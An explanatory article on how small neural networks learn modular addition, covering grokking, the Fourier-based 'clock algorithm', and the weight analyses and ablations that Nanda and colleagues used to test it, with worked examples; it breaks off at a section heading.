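# How small neural networks learn modular addition: the clock algorithm, how it was tested, and where it falls short

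## What is modular addition, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer a network that does it?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, which is written 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The result is the remainder when the ordinary sum is divided by 12, the modulus. With a modulus of p, the numbers being added run from 0 to p − 1, and so do their sums.

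Since 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks on this task and then tried to work out from the learned weights how the networks get the answer. In the best-known attempt, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues concluded that their network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Researchers now call this procedure the clock algorithm. Others have since found different methods that produce the same answer, and some dispute the 2023 account outright.

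Researchers train networks on modular addition to study how the networks work, because the task avoids most of what makes larger networks hard to study. They know the correct rule in advance. There are only p² possible inputs (12,769 when p = 113), so they can check all of them instead of a sample. The network is also small. Judging by the sizes of its matrices, the one in the 2023 study has about 226,000 weights, while a language model has billions.

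Researchers train the network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example with p = 5, where the training pairs are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these three facts and a network that has learned the rule both get a perfect training score. Only the held-out entries distinguish them. For 2 + 4, the lookup table has no entry, while the network outputs 1. The held-out entries come from the same table as the training pairs, so unusual inputs can't explain a failure on them.

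The network also receives each value from 0 to p − 1 as a separate symbol, with no digits or order to show that it is a number. As a result, adding modulo 96 and multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same task for the network, up to a renaming of the symbols. Any number-like arrangement of the inputs inside a trained network must therefore reflect the pattern of the sums.

### Grokking, and the first circles

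Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) to fill in the blanks of about a dozen operation tables, and found that it sometimes generalised long after it had fitted its training data. They called this late rise in test accuracy grokking. When the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, its accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 updates. Accuracy on the other half barely moved for 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up. Grokking was typical when the training set was near the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

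Accuracy is a coarse measure of this because it only measures how often the right answer gets the top score. Zhao points out that the probability of the right answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test pair without changing the accuracy, if one wrong answer stayed slightly more likely.

Power and colleagues also examined the output-layer weights of a network trained on modular addition. They plotted the weights in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional vectors, and joined each number to the number 8 greater. The lines traced out a loop. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, found a cleaner pattern in the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the input numbers. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most (principal component analysis).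 The plot showed no structure while the network had only memorised its training pairs, but the points formed a circle just as test accuracy became perfect.

That timing is suggestive, but Liu and colleagues interpreted it cautiously. No method of reducing 256 dimensions to two is guaranteed to reveal structure, so a shapeless early plot doesn't prove the structure was absent. In fact, when they projected the untrained embeddings onto the axes from the end of training, some of the final arrangement was already there.

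### One sum through a one-layer transformer

A circle in a plot leaves open how two points on it become a third. To answer that, Nanda and colleagues went through the weights of a one-layer transformer with p = 113. Take the sum 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113. The network handles it in these steps:

1. The input is three tokens: 100, 50 and an equals sign. Each number is a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's own place.
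2. The embedding matrix W_E turns each one-hot vector into a vector of 128 entries. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector just picks out one column, so the embedding of 100 is the column for 100. The network then adds a learned vector that marks the token's position.
3. Attention carries information from the two numbers to the equals sign. There are four attention heads. Each head gives every token a score, and a softmax (exponentiate the scores, then divide by their total) turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the token vectors, after a learned linear map.
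4. The network adds the four outputs to the vector already at the equals sign and passes the result to 512 neurons, known together as the MLP layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 128 entries plus a constant, which is its pre-activation, and applies the ReLU function: positive values pass unchanged and negative values become 0.
5. Two more matrices, W_out and W_U, turn the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit, here 37, is the network's output.

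During training, a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss on a pair is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. Equal probabilities for all 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113, about 4.73. The trained network's test loss is about 2.4 · 10⁻⁷, so it assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer.

Two simplifications make the network easier to read. The equals sign places only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention on itself, so the output of each head is close to

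A · v(a) + (1 − A) · v(b),

where v(a) and v(b) are the two embeddings after the head's linear map and A is the attention weight on the first number. A is not a constant: it depends on a and b.

The other simplification is to ignore the path that carries the step 4 vector around the neurons and adds it back afterwards. When Nanda and colleagues deleted this path, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose to 9.12 · 10⁻⁷, nearly four times as large but still negligible. So the logits are approximately W_L times the neuron activations, where W_L = W_U W_out is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns called the neuron-logit map. Each logit is therefore approximately a weighted sum of the 512 neuron activations.

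That deletion is an example of ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation and measuring how performance changes. The loss above came from setting the path to zero. Replacing the path with its average value over inputs gave a loss of 7.25 · 10⁻⁷. Setting the attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing.

The training set was 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs, and the test set was the rest. Training ran for 40,000 updates, each using all the training pairs, with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. At these settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per update. Power and colleagues had found that weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed on a table of permutations, compared with most other adjustments. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, and test accuracy followed after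 around 10,000 updates, so this network also grokked.

Splitting the full table this way has become standard. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses the same kind of split and the same loss, but its network has no attention. It adds the two embeddings and feeds the sum directly to the neurons.

### The Fourier transform of a list of weights

A row of the embedding matrix is a list of 113 values, one for each input number. These values are hard to interpret directly. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the list as a sum of waves, which for these networks is much shorter than the original list.

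The available waves are cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n), where n runs over the numbers 0 to p − 1, k is a whole number and w_k = 2πk/p. The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave completes as n goes from 0 to p. For p = 113 there are 56 different frequencies, because k and p − k give the same cosine and opposite sines. A cosine and a sine for each frequency, plus a constant, make 113 coefficients, as many as there were values, so the rewriting loses nothing.

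Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Let p = 5 and take the list

1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81.

We can measure how much of a given wave the list contains by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31. The products are 1 and four copies of −0.25, which sum to 0, so the list contains none of that wave. The cosine of frequency 2 has the same values as the list, and the products sum to 2.5. The two sines and the constant all give 0, so a single coefficient at frequency 2 describes all five irregular-looking values.

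The zeros occur because waves of different frequencies always cancel in this way over the full set of numbers 0 to p − 1. This property is called orthogonality.

Any list of numbers has a Fourier transform, so finding waves in a network's weights proves nothing by itself. A random list would spread over all 56 frequencies, so a matrix concentrated almost entirely on a few would be surprising. Researchers use the term "key frequencies" for the few that a network relies on. Each frequency k corresponds to a circle, because cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) are the coordinates of a point at angle w_k a. A network that holds both values has therefore placed the number a on that circle. At k = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle. At k = 2, each step is twice as long, so the numbers go round twice.

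Neuron activations and logits depend on both inputs, so their transform is two-dimensional and is built from products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b).

Real activations never match a formula exactly, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained. They add up the squared differences between the formula's values and the measured values, divide by the sum of the squared deviations of the measured values from their mean, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect fit scores 100%, and a formula that does no better than always giving the mean scores 0%.

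### What a mechanistic explanation claims

Anyone can inspect every weight in the addition network and multiply the matrices to get the right logits, but this doesn't explain how the network adds. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that writing a network out in full as one enormous function describes it completely without explaining it. On their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, how they interact, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. It should therefore let an experimenter predict the effect of changing a part. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that such an explanation must be falsifiable.

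The search for such explanations in neural networks is called mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists modular arithmetic among the cases that shaped the field, alongside early studies of how language models copy repeated text and keep track of names in a sentence.

Saying that an addition network "uses the clock algorithm" makes several claims that need different evidence. They concern what the network represents, which parts matter to its answers, and what operation turns one representation into the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws these distinctions in general terms, partly from the experience of neuroscientists.

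One claim about representation might be that the embeddings encode each number as a point on each of a few circles. The Fourier transform and the fraction of variance explained are suited to testing this. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond represents the word. Similarly, a circle could in principle be present in the embeddings without the network using it to compute the answer.

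Ablation deals with that worry, because if deleting a frequency from the network ruins its answers, the frequency matters. But the result of an ablation also depends on how the deletion affects other parts. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song, while permanently destroying the same region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disturbed regions downstream. The reverse happens in language models, where later components partly make up for a deleted attention head, making it look less important than it was.

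Knowing that part of a network matters doesn't establish what it does. Here the claim would be that a layer takes in points for a and b and uses a specific calculation to produce a point for a + b. To support that claim, a researcher has to find a prediction on which rival calculations differ, and then check it. Good performance and circular embeddings aren't enough. Liu and colleagues also trained a toy network designed to add the two embeddings before doing anything else. Its embeddings formed a circle too, but because the rest of the network receives only their sum, its answer can depend only on the midpoint between the two points. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied can combine its points in other ways. Deleting the circle would presumably ruin the performance of both networks, but it wouldn't show whether they use the circle in the same way.

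## How can sines and cosines add two numbers?

The clock algorithm replaces addition with rotation. On a twelve-hour clock face, each hour is a turn of 30°, so ten o'clock is at 300° and adding three hours turns the hand another 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. There is no need to check whether the sum has passed 12, because a full turn leaves the direction unchanged.

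Nanda and colleagues named the network's version of this Fourier multiplication. The name "clock" comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. With w_k = 2πk/p as before, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Replace a with the point (cos w_k a, sin w_k a) and b with the point (cos w_k b, sin w_k b). Both points lie on a circle of radius 1.
2. Compute the coordinates of the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. With α short for w_k a and β short for w_k b, so that α + β = w_k(a + b), they are:

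   cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

3. Give every possible answer c, from 0 to p − 1, the score

   cos w_k(a + b − c) = cos w_k(a + b) · cos w_k c + sin w_k(a + b) · sin w_k c.

4. Do the same for several values of k and add up the scores. The answer with the highest total is the output.

The two identities in step 2 are the angle-addition formulas, which follow from how a rotation moves points. Rotating the circle by an angle β moves (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). The point at angle α is cos α · (1, 0) + sin α · (0, 1), so the rotation moves it to cos α · (cos β, sin β) + sin α · (−sin β, cos β). This point is at angle α + β, so its coordinates give the formulas for cos(α + β) and sin(α + β).

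The score in step 3 measures how closely the point for c lines up with the point for a + b. It equals 1 when the points coincide, 0 when they are a quarter turn apart and −1 when they are opposite. The score is the same whether we use a + b or its remainder, because subtracting p from a + b changes the angle by w_k p = 2πk, which is k full turns. This is why k has to be a whole number.

### A sum worked through

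Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The ordinary sum is 9, so the answer is 2. At k = 1, each number is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, further round than the one before. That puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°, and their points are (−0.223, −0.975) and (−0.901, −0.434). Step 2 then gives

cos w_1(a + b) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin w_1(a + b) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975.

This is the point at 102.9°, which is twice 51.4° and so represents the number 2. In step 3, the answer 2 scores 1. Its neighbours on the circle, 1 and 3, have the next highest scores, at 0.623 each.

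### Why the second step needs multiplication

Step 3 also contains products, but a linear layer can compute them. For a given answer c, cos w_k c and sin w_k c never change, so they can be stored as weights. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. In the transformer, this layer would be W_L, the matrix from neurons to logits.

A linear layer can't compute the products in step 2, because both factors depend on the input. If the layer receives the coordinates of the two points, each output is the sum of a term that depends only on a and a term that depends only on b, whatever the weights. A given change in b therefore changes the output by the same amount for every a. But the change in cos w_k(a + b) depends on a. On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, moving b from 0 to 6 changes cos w_1(a + b) from 1 to −1 if a is 0, and from −1 to 1 if a is 6. Stacking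 more linear layers doesn't help, since the result is still linear.

No embedding can avoid the problem if everything after the embedding is linear. The score of each answer c then has the form f_c(a) + g_c(b), for some functions f_c and g_c. In the seven pairs that sum to 2 modulo 7, every number from 0 to 6 appears once as a and once as b, so the total score of answer 2 over these pairs is the sum of all the values of f_2 and g_2. The same is true of the seven pairs that sum to 3, so answers 2 and 3 each have the same total over both sets. The network therefore can't get both sets right, because answer 2 would need a higher total than answer 3 over the first set and a lower one over the second.

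So something in the network has to be non-linear, and for the clock algorithm it has to produce products of a-terms with b-terms. Zhong and colleagues list multiplication as the operation that the clock algorithm requires. The formula for the whole score at one frequency makes the requirement visible. If (a_x, a_y) is the point for a, and likewise for b and c, the score is

(a_x b_x − a_y b_y) c_x + (a_x b_y + a_y b_x) c_y.

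Every term contains one factor from a and one from b.

Squaring is one way to get such products, because

(cos w_k a + cos w_k b)² = cos² w_k a + cos² w_k b + 2 cos w_k a · cos w_k b,

and the last term is one of the products in step 2. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* uses neurons that square their input for most of its theory, which makes the algebra tractable. The trained networks in its main experiments use ReLU, which doesn't square anything. A transformer also has attention, where a weight that depends on both inputs multiplies the vectors for a and b. Zhong and colleagues regard this as crucial to the clock algorithm, while Nanda and colleagues assign the work to attention and the neurons together.

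### Adding up several frequencies

With one frequency the right answer already wins, so step 4 may look unnecessary. It matters because of the margin, meaning the right answer's score minus the score of its best rival. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
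| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.277 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.277 | −0.5 |

The margin is 0.377 with one frequency, 1.599 with two and 3.5 with all three. If these scores were the logits, the softmax would give the right answer a probability of 31%, then 59%, then 85%.

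Each single-frequency column contains the same seven values in a different order. At k = 1, the wrong answers closest to 2 on the circle are 1 and 3. At k = 2, where the steps are twice as long, they are 5 and 6, and at k = 3 they are 0 and 4. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is therefore usually far from it on another, where a low score reduces its total.

Each column is a cosine wave in c with a crest at the right answer, so the waves reinforce one another there. At other values of c, some waves are up and others are down, and they partly cancel.

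When p = 7 and every available frequency is used, all six wrong answers tie at −0.5. To see why, suppose an answer is wrong by d, so that its score at frequency k is cos w_k d. As k runs from 0 to p − 1, the points at angles w_k d are spread evenly round the circle (for a prime p, each of the p positions occurs once), so their cosines sum to 0. The k = 0 term is 1, so the other terms sum to −1. These come in equal pairs, k and p − k, and the total score includes one cosine from each pair, so it is −1/2. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so the total is (p − 1)/2, or 3 when p = 7. Adding 1/2 to every total and multiplying by 2/p makes the right answer's score exactly 1 and every other score exactly 0. Zhao gives the same identity in complex numbers, where a point on the circle is a single number and step 2 is a single multiplication.

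### How many frequencies are enough?

In principle, one frequency is enough. If k shares no factor with p, as is the case whenever p is prime, different answers have different points on the circle, and only the right one scores 1. (With p = 12 and k = 2, numbers six apart land on the same point and tie.) *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that a network with only two hidden neurons can do the task exactly if the neurons apply a sine function instead of ReLU. The first layer can add the plain angles w_1 a and w_1 b, which is a linear operation. The sine function then replaces the multiplication, with one neuron giving the sine of the total and the other giving the cosine, which is a sine shifted by a quarter turn.

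With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answer. At p = 113 and k = 1, neighbouring answers are about 3.2° apart, so the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos 3.2°, a margin of about 0.0015. Any other single k gives the same margin, but different answers come second. A network can increase the margin by multiplying all its scores by a constant, but the constant would have to be about 4,500 to make the right answer a thousand times as probable as the next-best one. That would require large weights, which weight decay penalises.

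Adding a few more frequencies makes it much easier to separate the right answer from its rivals. Suppose the frequencies are random, and call a rival close on a given circle if it lies within a tenth of a turn of the right answer, on either side. Each rival has about a one in five chance of being close on any one circle, and about a 1 in 15,600 chance of being close on all six of six circles. When p = 113 there are 112 rivals, but they come in mirror-image pairs with equal scores, so only 56 need to be considered. The probability that any rival is close on all six circles is therefore less than half a percent. Otherwise, every rival is more than a tenth of a turn away on at least one circle, and scores at least 0.19 less than the right answer there. Each extra frequency cuts the probability of a rival being close on every circle by a factor of five, so a modulus five times as large needs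 only one more frequency. The number of frequencies needed thus grows with the logarithm of p.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, turn this kind of reasoning into a formula. They assume that a network's score for c is the sum of cos w_k(a + b − c) over m frequencies, all with equal weight, and that each frequency is an independent random draw. Let δ be the margin they ask for, as a fraction of the right answer's score m, and let ρ be the probability of getting it. Their theorem states that if

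m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every rival by more than δm. For p = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is (9.455 + 3.219)/2.447, or about 5.18. So six frequencies suffice, with a margin above 0.6. For a modulus of a million, the same settings call for only 13.

This theorem is closer to an estimate, and the paper's appendix calls the argument a heuristic. The argument replaces the loss on each circle, 1 − cos x, with x²/2, which is accurate for small angles but overstates the loss for large ones. It then estimates the share of frequency choices that would leave some rival too close on all the circles at once, and simplifies the result with Stirling's approximation, a standard formula for factorials. For small m, this simplification makes the estimate conservative. The unsimplified expression gives six frequencies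 about a 99% chance of reaching the margin, well above the required 90%.

The assumption of random frequencies matters. With the six lowest frequencies, k = 1 to 6, at p = 113, the answers on either side of the right one are close to it on all six circles, so the margin is only about 0.14. More scattered frequencies can give a much larger margin. With equal weights, the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their trained network give the right answer a score of 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers about 2.59, a margin of 2.41. Multiplying those scores by about 3 would give the thousand-to-one odds that required a factor of about 4,500 with one frequency.

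Since the guaranteed margin is a fixed fraction of m, it grows as frequencies are added. McCracken and colleagues conclude that if the number of frequencies is proportional to ln p, the margin is too, and the probability of each wrong answer after the softmax shrinks as a power of p. Their argument depends only on the final scores, so it applies however the network computes them. They use it to support a different account of the whole computation, in which the network carries out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders under several smaller moduli.

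They also counted the frequencies in networks trained with moduli from single digits up to 4,999, and found that logarithmic curves fit the counts closely. Single-frequency solutions were rare and appeared only at the extremes of the training settings they tried.

Some networks learn far more frequencies than they need. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a network with p = 23, one layer of 512 neurons and one-hot inputs that go straight to the neurons, which learned all 11 available frequencies. In McCracken and colleagues' one-hot networks with a single hidden layer, the number of frequencies was also about half the modulus. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced it to a handful. Using every frequency gives the best possible margin, which could explain why some networks do so, but McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why changing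 the architecture reduces the number.

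## What evidence showed that a trained transformer adds this way?

The clock algorithm solves modular addition, but a trained network could use another method. Nanda and colleagues based their claim that the one-layer transformer with p = 113 uses the clock algorithm on four kinds of evidence: periodic patterns throughout the network, the weights between its neurons and its logits, the outputs of individual neurons and attention heads, and ablations. They then repeated parts of the analysis on about 30 other networks.

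### Periodic patterns

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each of the 128 rows of the embedding matrix W_E and measured the size of each frequency across all the rows. Only six of the 56 frequencies had more than a negligible size. This concentration isn't a coincidence, because in a random matrix of this shape each frequency would have about 1.8% of the total sum of squares, and few would differ from that by more than a fifth.

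Later parts of the network use five of the six frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies. The network represents the sixth but hardly uses it.

The later parts of the network are periodic too. As a and b vary, one head's attention to the first number oscillates at frequency k = 35, and one neuron's activation oscillates at k = 42. The two-dimensional Fourier transform of the logits has only 20 sizeable components out of 12,769. At each key frequency, these are the four products of cos w_k a or sin w_k a with cos w_k b or sin w_k b.

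The clock algorithm needs these products, but the same four make up cos w_k(a − b), so a list of components doesn't determine how the network combines the two numbers. Nanda and colleagues call the periodicity suggestive evidence. It mainly supports the claim that the network represents numbers as points on circles and that five of those circles affect the output.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, ran the same kind of analysis with p = 97 and again found a few dominant frequencies in the embeddings for addition. For multiplication, the embeddings used all the frequencies about equally, so the method doesn't find a few dominant frequencies in every network that has learned an arithmetic table. A multiplication network may still have circles, since its task is addition with the numbers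 renamed, and a circle in the renamed order would look spread across many frequencies in the usual order. Furuta and colleagues assumed that their network used the clock algorithm because it has attention, but they didn't test this.

They also found that networks could learn addition with random embeddings that stayed fixed throughout training, even though such embeddings have no dominant frequencies. This is possible because 97 random vectors of 128 entries are almost certain to be linearly independent, so a later linear map can still extract the sine or cosine of any number's angle. Sparse embeddings are therefore a clue to the algorithm, but a network could run it without them.

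### From the neurons to the logits

The neuron-logit map W_L has one column per neuron, which lists how much that neuron adds to each of the 113 answers. When Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the columns, they found almost nothing outside the five key frequencies. With one cosine and one sine for each, that leaves ten waves, so the entry of W_L for answer c and neuron n is approximately

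Σ_k [u_k(n) · cos w_k c + v_k(n) · sin w_k c],

where u_k and v_k are lists of 512 coefficients, one per neuron. The part of W_L that this formula misses has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of less than 0.55% of the whole. A matrix of this shape could have needed as many as 113 such waves.

The logits are approximately W_L times the neuron activations. So if we add up the activations using the coefficients in u_k as weights, the total is the amount of cos w_k c in the logits. In the clock algorithm, this total should be a multiple of cos w_k(a + b), and the total for v_k should be a multiple of sin w_k(a + b). Nanda and colleagues computed these totals for every pair of inputs. With x short for w_14 a and y short for w_14 b, the two largest terms for u_14 were

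44.6 cos x · cos y − 43.6 sin x · sin y ≈ 44.1 cos(x + y).

This is the angle-addition formula with nearly equal coefficients. A single multiple of cos w_14(a + b) explains 93.2% of the variance in the total, the lowest figure for the ten directions; the highest is 98.2%. The difference between 44.6 and 43.6 adds a term of 0.5 cos w_14(a − b), which is far too small to account for the unexplained 6.8%. The rest must come from smaller terms, which the published table leaves out.

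Nanda and colleagues also fitted the logits with a sum of α_k cos w_k(a + b − c) over the key frequencies, choosing the five coefficients α_k by least squares. This sum explains 95% of the variance in the roughly 1.44 million logits, 113 for each pair of inputs.

This second fit is hardly independent of the first. Once W_L has the form above, saying that the ten totals follow cos w_k(a + b) and sin w_k(a + b) is almost the same as saying that the logits follow the formula. The second fit mainly adds a check on the path around the neurons, which the calculation with W_L ignores. Together, the two fits show that the neurons' outputs already contain the sine and cosine of the summed angle, so the network must combine a and b either in the attention heads or in the neurons.

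### Neurons and attention heads

Nanda and colleagues studied what individual neurons contribute by fitting each neuron's activations with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency. The polynomial can contain a constant, the cosine and sine of each number's angle at that frequency, and products of any two of these terms. Because sin² = 1 − cos², at most 13 of its coefficients are independent. Overfitting isn't a serious concern, since each fit uses 12,769 activations.

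The polynomial explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. The neurons also divide by frequency. For example, 44 of them respond to a and b at k = 14, and their columns in W_L contain only the sine and cosine of that frequency. The network therefore seems to handle each frequency in a separate group of neurons and add the results at the end, as in step 4 of the clock algorithm.

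Products can also arise in the attention heads. As described earlier, the output of a head is close to A · v(a) + (1 − A) · v(b), where A is its attention weight on the first number. Nanda and colleagues found that in each of the four heads, A is close to

½ + g (cos w_k a − cos w_k b) + h (sin w_k a − sin w_k b),

with one frequency per head and two constants, g and h. The formula explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance.

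Suppose for simplicity that h = 0, and that one entry of v(a) is sin w_k a at the same frequency. With x now short for w_k a and y for w_k b, that entry of the head's output is

½ (sin x + sin y) + g (cos x − cos y)(sin x − sin y).

The product of the last two brackets is ½ sin 2x + ½ sin 2y − sin(x + y), so the head produces a multiple of sin w_k(a + b), plus terms that depend on a alone or b alone. An entry of cos w_k a gives cos w_k(a + b) in the same way, but with an equal amount of cos w_k(a − b), which the rest of the network would have to cancel or leave unused.

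This calculation requires the attention weights to be roughly linear in the attention scores. Softmax is not a linear function, but it is close enough to one here. When Nanda and colleagues replaced it with the best straight-line fit, the test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 · 10⁻⁷.

Only two of the four heads contribute products to the combined output. One has an attention pattern at k = 35 and the other at k = 52, and the vectors each carries contain almost only that same frequency. The other two heads carry all five key frequencies in nearly identical amounts. When one gives the first number, a, an attention weight of A, the other gives it almost exactly 1 − A, so their products cancel and their outputs add up to v(a) + v(b). Nanda and colleagues suggest that this pair of heads compensates for small embeddings, which weight decay favours.

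Attention therefore supplies products at only two of the five key frequencies. At k = 14, 41 and 42, the neurons receive little more than separate terms for a and b, but their outputs contain products of those terms. Those products must come from the neurons' ReLU function.

*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a direct test of the neurons' role in a different transformer, which learned modular sums both with and without variables. The researchers left out the second layer's attention weights, added the vectors for a and b, and fed the total to that layer's neurons. This reduced network got 99.94% of all pairs right, so in that transformer, at least, the addition doesn't depend on attention weights that vary with the input.

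### What the ablations test

The fits describe what parts of the network compute, and ablations test whether the answers depend on it. If deleting something ruins performance, the network needs it. If the network still works after everything else has gone, that thing is sufficient. Nanda and colleagues ran both kinds of test, with these results:

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ |
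| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted polynomials | 2.48 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos w_k(a + b) and sin w_k(a + b) terms in the neuron activations | 5.54 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of α_k cos w_k(a + b − c) | 4.7 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions u_k and v_k in the neuron activations | 1.19 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |

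For comparison, giving all answers the same probability has a loss of 4.73. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while deleting any of the other 51 frequencies did no harm. (Nanda and colleagues also used versions of these ablations to follow the network during training.)

Two of these tests were much easier to pass than others. W_L barely responds to anything outside the ten directions, so keeping only those directions was almost certain to preserve the network's performance, and deleting them was almost certain to ruin it. These results confirm the approximation of W_L but add little about what the neurons compute.

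Deleting a single key frequency shows that the network needs it to keep its loss low, but not necessarily to get the right answer. If the logits followed the fitted formula exactly, the four remaining waves would still all peak at the right answer, which would keep the highest score. The loss would rise because that answer's lead over the other answers would shrink.

The tests that keep only functions of a + b have a different weakness, because the substitute can add by itself. The sum of α_k cos w_k(a + b − c) is highest at the right answer for any positive coefficients α_k. Suppose a lookup table gives the right answer a logit of 20 on each training pair and gives 0 to everything else. Its training loss is about 2.3 · 10⁻⁷, and it contains nothing about the test pairs. If we fit the same formula to its logits, using the five key frequencies, each α_k is 0.6 · 20/113, or about 0.106. These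 coefficients are positive, so the substitute gets every sum right, including those missing from the table.

Perfect accuracy after this substitution would therefore prove nothing, but the low loss does support the explanation. The lookup table's loss would still be about 4.2, because the right answer scores only 0.53. Getting it down to 4.7 · 10⁻⁸ would take coefficients of about 7 each if they were equal. So these waves are far larger in the trained network's logits than stored training answers could make them.

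Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) recognised a similar problem in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They split the logits of grokking networks into waves of the form cos w_k(a + b − c) and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. But memorisation also gives the right answer a high logit on the training pairs, so the waves include some of its contribution. Varma and colleagues therefore expected their measure to overestimate the strength of the trigonometric algorithm.

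I find no such shortcut in the replacement of the 433 neurons.

The polynomial test is the most convincing of the sufficiency tests because nothing in the polynomials guarantees a right answer. Nanda and colleagues fitted each one to a single neuron's activations without using the correct sum, and it could contain cos w_k(a − b) as easily as cos w_k(a + b). Replacing those neurons with their polynomials still raised the loss by only 3%, so whatever the polynomials miss hardly affects the answers.

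### Why deleting parts can lower the loss

Several of the changes in the table improved the network's performance. The improvements look large because the losses are so small. If each test pair had only one serious rival answer, a loss of 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ would correspond to a margin of about 15.2 and a loss of 4.7 · 10⁻⁸ to a margin of about 16.9, so a fivefold drop in loss would mean a margin about 11% wider.

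Removing noise from the logits is enough to produce a drop like this. If noise raises the margin by 1 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the loss is multiplied by 0.37 on the first half and by 2.72 on the second, so the average rises by 54%. Removing the noise reverses this increase, even though the noise helped on as many pairs as it hurt.

One likely source of noise is leftover memorisation. Varma and colleagues argue that a network can finish training with both a strong generalising mechanism and a weak memorising one. The memorising mechanism has no stored answer for a test pair and may raise the logits of wrong answers. In one run they examined, the test loss kept falling late in training, even though the trigonometric part of the right answer's logit was shrinking and the memorised part was already close to zero. They inferred that training was removing wrong-answer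 logits left over from memorisation.

That inference is plausible but hard to check. Nobody had worked out how the network memorises, so Varma and colleagues defined the memorised part as whatever remained after they subtracted the waves. The remainder would also include any errors in the network's trigonometry, such as stray cos w_k(a − b) terms.

A lower loss also means that the substitute isn't an exact copy of the network. A complete description would reproduce the network's small errors and so have the same loss of 2.41 · 10⁻⁷. The cleaned-up versions keep the part of the computation that gives good answers and omit the rest.

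### Other seeds and other networks

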